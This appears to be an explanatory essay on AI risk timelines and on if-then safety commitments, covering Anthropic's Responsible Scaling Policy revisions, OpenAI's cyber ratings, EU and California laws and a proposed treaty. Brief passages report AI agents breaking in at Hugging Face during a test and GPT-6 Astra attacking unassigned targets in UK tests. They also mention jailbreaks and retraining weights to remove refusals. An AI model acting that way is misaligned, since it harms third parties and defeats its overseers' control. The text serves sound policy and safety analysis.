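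Jones finds that how long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (a relative risk aversion of 1), society should use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra wealth loses its appeal somewhat faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), society should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. Two people could therefore agree about everything AI will do and still disagree by decades about how long to use it. Jones also finds that people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer, since using it could then save lives as well as endanger them.

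Slowing AI down is another way to gain preparation time, but it prolongs people's exposure to other existential risks that a well-behaved superintelligence could remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. On these figures, delay reduces the total risk as long as all the other risks add less than one percentage point a year. Natural risks, such as asteroids, add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, but engineered diseases and other new technologies could add much more. The result depends heavily on McAleese's guess about how fast safety research progresses.

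A government can also keep its options open without slowing anything down, by making sure it can act quickly later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that early rules may stifle innovation or lock in mistakes, while late ones may come after governments have lost the chance to act. They conclude that governments should build regulatory capacity now, before they know which rules they will need. This fits Ord's advice to start with general-purpose resources. It also answers the common argument that governments should wait for better information, because a government that does nothing now may have no one who understands AI well enough to use that information when it arrives.

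### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time to adapt. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can be fast, but in their view both the benefits and the risks come mainly from use, which is slow.

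Safety is one reason organizations are slow to adopt new AI methods. One study looked at about 50 applications that make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still use statistical techniques that are decades old, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, the health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis that did well in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the illness yet.

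Organisations also take time to reorganise. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

AI also has to learn from the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could collect more driving experience only as the cars became safe enough for the road.

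Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to catastrophe, arguing that an AI has to perform well on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be sent back for repair long before it controlled a factory. An AI that pretended to behave well would be harder to catch, but they consider deception an engineering problem and think better AI can help detect it.

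They call catastrophe from misaligned AI a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast speculative risks with the risk of nuclear war, which depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

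They would therefore reject the arithmetic in the worked example above. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no reliable model of how one would happen. Instead of weighing up probabilities, they want governments to choose policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong. The main strategy they recommend is *resilience*, which means taking action before harm occurs in order to limit the damage when it does. They divide it into four groups of measures:

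1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building knowledge and capacity, for example through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency from developers.
3. Direct protection that helps in any future, including early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers.
4. Spreading AI and control over it more widely, for example by releasing models openly and having several regulators instead of one.

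They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies. The fourth depends on their own view being right, and they admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend it cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course.

They reject *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, and if everyone depended on a few models, one flaw could expose everyone, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would put defences where an attack does its damage. For instance, filters and secure browsers work better against fraudulent emails than trying to stop a model from writing persuasive text, because an honest advertiser may ask for the same text.

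The break-in at Hugging Face counts against part of this argument. The agents broke in during a test, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption gave no protection. But the obvious remedies are better sandboxes and better security at the companies under attack, which are the sort of defences Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### The case against treating AI as normal

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without going through the hospital. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These surveys count anyone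 who uses AI, however little, so they don't contradict the low share of working hours spent using it. But they do show that people can start using AI without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

The group's scenario also depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI, rather than most of the economy. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products, so they could automate their research while hospitals and factories were still deciding whether to adopt AI. This is probably the group's strongest objection, because slow adoption elsewhere would not give people more time to prepare if the danger began inside AI companies.

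They also doubt that learning from the real world has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the decades spent on self-driving cars may show only that current AI needs far more examples than people do. If AI learned to use data as efficiently as a person, much of the delay could disappear. That is possible, but the comparison leaves out everything a teenager has learned about the world before starting to drive.

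The group finds the idea of a speculative risk incoherent. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could settle whether one will happen, too. The group compares dismissing speculative risks to the mood of early March 2020, when some people saw that COVID-19 cases were growing exponentially but thought a global disaster too unproven to plan for.

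Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on uncertain risks and don't claim that those risks are zero. The dispute is about what to do before that research is finished. Kokotajlo made a similar point with his parody about the CDC. The group adds that people also regret starting late on slower problems, such as climate change and antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Even if dangerous AI were 50 years away, the group would want some preparation now, because today's children will be among the people alive then.

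Slow economic change and serious danger can also go together. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer a critic who finds AI's effect on the economy so far consistent with a normal technology. He still fears that AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields, and wants governments to restrict what companies release. They reply that resilience can deal with such risks without extraordinary powers, but also discuss why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. That reluctance is a serious problem for their position, because governments may neglect these defences until an emergency and waste the time that slow diffusion gives them.

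*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against seeing AI as just another tool, but it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because defences need to keep up with attackers. A government can therefore invest in resilience without believing that AI will diffuse slowly.

### What both sides would start now

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can simply compromise between their view and the fear of superintelligence, because some defences against the risks in one view worsen the risks in the other. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* includes a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with the scenario *AI 2027*. But in November 2025 they and three *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

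Kapoor and colleagues' agreement depends on what they call *strong AGI*, AI that can learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a broadly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. None of them expected it before 2029, although the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". They all thought AI might soon beat experts on most existing tests and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029.

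The policies they share would fit comfortably in the cheapest row of the worked example:

- research on alignment, and on ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails;
- independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and detailed safety reports from developers;
- enough expertise in government to follow what AI companies are doing;
- keeping current AI away from autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and data centres;
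- watching for rapid AI self-improvement that a company keeps secret.

They still disagree about whether these measures are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to limit the damage even if alignment remains imperfect. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as essential. The shared list includes no general limit on how capable AI may become, so it gives little guidance on the more demanding measures, where a worried person and a sceptic would disagree.

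The agreement about the next few years is a problem for anyone waiting for a sign before preparing. The statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop whose participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. If a normal future and a dangerous one look much the same until strong AGI is close, the evidence that distinguishes them may leave very little time to prepare. The authors said they were working on measurements that would tell the two futures apart earlier.

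One possible sign is a fairly general personal assistant that works "out of the box". According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has said that he would significantly change his assessment if such an assistant existed in 2025–26. Today's agents can do far more than those of 2025, but people could disagree about how reliable an assistant must be to meet that description.

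### Spreading effort across early and late dates

*Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) recommends preparing for several possible futures because experts disagree widely about AI timelines and most of them are individually very uncertain. Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

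Giving a single date hides this uncertainty. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Under this forecast, a government that planned only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

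Ord warns officials against choosing whichever date they prefer from the credible range. If experts give the local volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't ignore that risk just because they also think it may not erupt. Ord also thinks officials can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since that probably won't happen until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be left.

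Someone could use a simple rule to divide a budget between preparing for AI that comes early and AI that comes late. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on one case adds a fixed benefit if that case occurs. The best plan then splits the money in proportion to each case's probability multiplied by how much preparation matters in that case. The table applies this rule to the two forecasts, where "early" means by about the start of 2029.

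| Forecaster | Chance of early arrival | Share of budget for early dates | Share if early preparation matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| Ord | 10% | 10% | 18% |

Early preparation might matter more because the world is least ready now. Ord therefore wants governments, universities and civil society to give early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone justifies. He suspects that professionals who already work on AI risk may have gone too far by betting on an early date.

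Some of the best work is useful only if AI comes late. In 2009, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since, and he estimates that it has achieved thousands of times as much as his own donations would have. AI governance was barely a field when he first heard of it ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Someone convinced that everything would be over in three years would not have started either project. However, Ord chose successful examples, and many new organisations and fields fail.

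Late arrival would also change which plans make sense. By 2035, different companies may lead the field, the balance of power between America and China may have shifted, and the public may feel much more strongly about AI. A plan that depends on today's officials or models could be useless by then. People may also have stopped listening to those who have spent years predicting imminent catastrophe.

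Hedging is different from choosing the plan someone would regret least, which *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists as a planning mistake because the aim should be to do the most good. For example, someone who would feel terrible about being unprepared in 2028 might spend all their money preparing for that year, even if it could prevent much more harm in the 2030s.

### Does early concern distract from present harms?

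Etzioni, like Richards and colleagues, thinks concern about existential risk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. If they are right, starting early has a downside that the worked example leaves out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns the attention of companies and politicians toward the future. Second, if it does these things, it distracts people from real present harms.

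Swoboda and colleagues find the evidence for the first step weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking more about extinction. But ChatGPT could have caused both increases, and they find no evidence that the talk caused the investment. Extra money could help solve present problems as well as future ones. Executives signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and others with no AI company to promote.

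Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Participants who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

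These results count strongly against the idea that worry is a fixed quantity, so that more concern about extinction must mean less concern about biased software. But the experiments measured only what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not how newspapers divide their pages over several years or which bills a parliament has time to debate. If a regulator assigns five of its ten investigators to extinction risk, it has only five left for everything else, however worried the public is about both.

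## How to fix a response in advance

Some safeguards are too burdensome to adopt while nobody knows whether AI will ever make them necessary. A company or government can instead decide now what it will do if AI reaches a stated capability, and take on most of the burden only if that happens. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, explains how such a promise or rule, called an *if-then commitment*, could work. Its general form is that if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay building or releasing the model until they are.

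Holden Karnofsky had helped METR work out the idea in 2023 and encouraged companies to adopt it. He disclosed in the paper that he was married to the president of Anthropic, where he now works.

### Weapons expertise, step by step

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it to kill. A model that could coach anyone through the work would greatly increase the number of people able to do it. A commitment to guard against this danger has five steps.

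1. The developer names the *tripwire capability*. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.
2. The developer tests its models for signs of that capability.
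3. It acts when the tests suggest that the capability is near, which leaves a margin for error.
4. Two safeguards must then be in place. A determined user must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
5. If the developer can't provide both safeguards, it doesn't release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as soon as warning signs appeared.

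Both safeguards are necessary because people can get around a model's training in two ways. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often defeat the refusals with patterns of dialogue known as jailbreaks. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore can't keep this commitment with current methods, however well the original model refuses.

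The most direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but running it would be irresponsible. Researchers can instead have volunteers do similarly difficult laboratory work with something harmless, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI and advise volunteers by chat, then turn the volunteers' questions into quick tests for models. In most testing, researchers do something simpler and ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

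A model that does badly on such easy questions could hardly coach a weapon-maker, but one that does well might not be able to either. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore wants developers to also describe a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. In this example, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes, no practical test could show that it lacks the capability, so the developer should act as though it may have it.

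Anthropic's first policy shows how a developer can calculate the margin. The company measured progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It planned to test models each time effective compute quadrupled, and to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold. Since effective compute would grow only fourfold between tests, a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would still be below the threshold at the next.

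Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an illustration. At that rate, the sixfold margin would last about ten months. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year and the margin would last about five months. Safeguards that take a year to build would be late in either case. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in 2024 because it couldn't predict with any confidence how large the margin needed to be.

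Karnofsky would reserve this much work for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon, have a plausible route to harm, and require safeguards that are hard to build. The potential damage must also be at least tens of billions of dollars, even after society has reacted. AI that helps with fraud might not qualify, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. Besides advising novices, his candidates are helping a state's weapons programme, making persuasion much cheaper, helping a state's cyber operations, finding or using software flaws much faster, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

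Damage on that scale is far short of an existential catastrophe, so someone who doubts that AI could end humanity may still want several of these tripwires.

### Why people who disagree can accept the same rule

People can agree on an if-then commitment without agreeing on when the capability will arrive, because each side expects the commitment to be worth its cost. Suppose testing costs $20 million and the safeguards cost $1 billion, but the developer has to buy the safeguards only if the capability appears. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of that expects the commitment to cost $70 million, while someone who thinks the chance is 90% expects it to cost $920 million and provide important safeguards.

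Karnofsky thinks tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, so people who consider the risk huge and imminent may find any such rule too lax. Such rules also fit poorly with harms that build up from many small incidents, like those on Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, because there may be no single capability to name.

The agreement may not last, either. Once a model comes near the tripwire, both sides have to decide whether the "if" has happened, and a wrong answer would now do significant harm to one of them.

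Many companies have nevertheless made promises of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published policies by December 2025. Nine included capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to come first, then industry standards and audits, then laws based on whatever had worked. He warned in 2024 that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

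### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these documents, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the levels American laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. More capable models required stricter safeguards, and the company would pause if those weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

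The company has changed the policy repeatedly.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | An early level of ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing, where it previously triggered stricter safeguards. Tests can be six months apart, up from three. |
| March 2025 | New thresholds cover help for state weapons programmes and the automation of entry-level AI research. Anthropic no longer promises to design tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one. |
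| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders. |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the general pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. |
| April–July 2026 | Four revisions follow. Two redefine the threshold for automated AI research, and one redefines the threshold for novel weapons. |

The early versions did affect what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed classifiers, separate programs that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block dangerous content about weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. On its policy page, Anthropic also admits to lapses in the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

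In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 rewrite the policy's most significant update so far. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the stricter safeguards are now mostly recommendations.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to make a convincing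 case.

It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that companies could not provide some of the later safeguards on their own. A report from the research organisation RAND describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Chris Painter of METR said in a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, that the most dangerous capabilities might require security or evidence of alignment that isn't technically possible today. If nobody can carry out the "then" in an if-then commitment, the commitment is in effect a commitment to stop.

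Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The company deserves some credit for openly admitting that it was withdrawing the promise.

Critics focused more on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz adds in a follow-up post that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. Yudkowsky said he had never believed in the policy and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

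Karnofsky defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But a commenter there recalled that employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and had said that outsiders should hold the company to it. Karnofsky is right that the policy allowed Anthropic to back out, so outsiders should never have treated the pledge as strong evidence of what the company would do at the threshold.

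Version 3.0 added public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find faults through its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. This shows that a nonbinding goal can still produce work. However, Anthropic chooses the goals and intends them to be achievable.

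In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei described the six-week delay as proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had caused it. A company can therefore slow down without a tripwire, but outsiders then can't know in advance when it will.

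### Thresholds that nobody can see crossed

Automated AI research has been even harder to define than help with biological weapons. In early February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

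The current threshold is much higher. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress has become twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier thresholds may be sensible. It now discusses the risk of sabotage by its models in regular risk reports, and this discussion partly replaces the written safety case that the entry-level threshold would have required.

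Anthropic has had to clarify even "twice as fast" more than once. In April it explained that the phrase refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross the threshold. In July it decided that the threshold would also not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it by as much.

METR's October estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic shows why these details matter. The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were well above or below it. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to AI capabilities in general. Even good evidence from inside the company therefore can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

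A developer also has to choose what to compare a model with. Suppose each of five successive models makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the model before it. No single release doubles the novice's chance of success, but the five together multiply it by about 7.6. OpenAI avoids this problem in its weapons threshold by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

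When a test is inconclusive, a developer can act as if the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it has done this with its safeguards against weapons. The policy works well when safeguards are affordable, but a company will find it much harder to accept a long pause over an ambiguous result.

### OpenAI's ratings for cyber capabilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before release. A Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

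For cybersecurity, version 2 of the framework (April 2025) reserves Critical for models that can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI first treated a launch as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, which the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* describes as a precaution. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, about seven months after the first High rating, *Path to Astra* named Astra OpenAI's first Critical model for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported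 that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

Two days after giving Astra the Critical rating, OpenAI began releasing it to selected organisations. The version intended for wider use refuses advanced cyber requests. The release is consistent with the current rule, which allows development and release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework's first version, as Karnofsky described in 2024, set fixed limits under which OpenAI would not release a model rated above "medium" after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated "critical". OpenAI could argue that Astra's safeguards would have satisfied the old rule too, but the current rule no longer requires it to show that they lower the rating to a stated level.

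TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* shows the behavior those safeguards have to contain. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refuses dangerous requests could still do this, although the classifiers might have blocked some of the attacks.

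### A test for moved thresholds

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that people act as though they had written their commitments several years ago. Its example is an imagined 2020 commitment to pause if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to act as an agent. AI has since done all of these things, or nearly all. The post concludes that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have fully adopted them. It argues that disputes over whether AI has really met each condition are beside the point, because the time to pause is when a system looks potentially dangerous.

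As a policy, this is hard to defend. Nobody made these commitments in 2020, and someone who invents them now already knows which capabilities arrived. Some may also have been bad rules. Software that books a meeting has some ability to act as an agent but threatens no one. Researchers might never agree on safeguards, and then the pause would never end.

The argument is more useful for testing changes to a real policy. An observer can apply the old rule to the new situation, check whether it requires anything the new rule doesn't, and then look at the reason for the change. New evidence that the danger is smaller is a good reason to relax a rule, but the difficulty of following it isn't, because the purpose of deciding in advance was to settle whether to accept that difficulty before facing it.

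Anthropic's changes only partly pass this test. In October 2024, the company said that the early level of autonomous replication didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards after all, and that it had chosen the original threshold while still learning about the threats. That reason is about danger and may well be correct, but Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, since its ASL-3 safeguards were seven months from being ready. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 standard because it thought weapons advice was more likely to spread through a jailbreak than through theft. This reason is also about danger, but Anthropic made the change in the same month that it first applied the standard.

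Version 3.0 fails the test. Anthropic didn't say the danger had turned out to be smaller, and it still recommends strict safeguards for the industry. It withdrew the pledge because of ambiguous tests, slow governments, safeguards it couldn't build alone, and competitors who might not stop. Those may be good reasons for a company to change its plans, but the public most needed the original promise to hold under those same conditions.

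### Competitors without the rule

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but it gave up its pledge to pause because it thought the situation likely.

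Anthropic still promises to delay development in some circumstances if it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly has a significant lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor at that level can make such an argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
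| A close competitor can't make such an argument | No promise to delay |

The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. But it makes no promise for the situation that people who fear a race consider most likely. And if every developer promises only to match careful competitors, they can all be careless without breaking a promise.

Karnofsky foresaw part of this problem in 2024, when he suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for when a developer outside the agreement is close to building more capable models. OpenAI added something similar in April 2025, saying in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly.

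Such clauses keep a careful company from losing its place to a reckless one, but they also make every promise depend on the least careful serious competitor. METR's December 2025 list contains no Chinese company, and the policies of Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development. A rule that applies to everyone would have to come from governments.

### Triggers in law

The laws now in force use triggers that are easy to measure. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares these laws with a treaty proposed by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit.

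| Rule | What trips it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | The developer notifies the Commission, which can also designate other models | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and security |
| California's SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations, plus the revenue test for most duties | The developer, which also sets its own capability thresholds | The developer must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents |
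| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (proposed) | AI comes too close to escaping human control | Public AI safety institutes | Countries halt potentially unsafe training and check on one another |

Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then three years after a model is trained with 10²⁵ operations, a developer can match it with one twenty-seventh as many and stay below the European limit. The Commission can designate such a model itself. The limit is also too low to serve as a warning of anything new, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already exceeded it in 2023. The limit determines which developers have to assess their models, and the capability thresholds apply afterwards.

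Those thresholds look much like the voluntary ones. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is close to an if-then commitment, but the developer still chooses the thresholds and makes the first judgement about whether a model has crossed them.

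California leaves even more to the developer. A company must publish a framework that says how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow that framework. A company that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have prevented a rewrite like Anthropic's. Anthropic also keeps the framework it publishes for legal purposes separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce a promise made in the policy. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

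None of these laws automatically stops development when AI reaches a named capability. Amodei wants legislation to go further, and in his November essay he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, risk assessments that include models used only inside a company, and measures to prevent AI from building its own successors without people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that competent management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and he thinks the standards that Anthropic holds up as an example are woefully inadequate.

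### A treaty that takes effect at the threshold

The proposed treaty is the only one of the three rules in the table that would require a halt. Otto (2024), in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, wants at least the United States and China to sign it before AI comes close to escaping human control. It would not affect current systems or specialised ones, such as those for climate modelling. Once the most powerful countries had joined, each would have a reason to verify that the others were complying and to stop anyone else from building uncontrollable AI. This addresses the problem of competitors who aren't bound by the rule, which no company's policy can solve.

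Otto leaves it to the safety institutes to decide how close is too close. He argues that they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private companies that build them. He had promised a solution in the original title, and a commenter objected that the institutes would have to supply the most important part of it. Otto agreed that others would have to work out a great deal, including when to pause, and changed the title.

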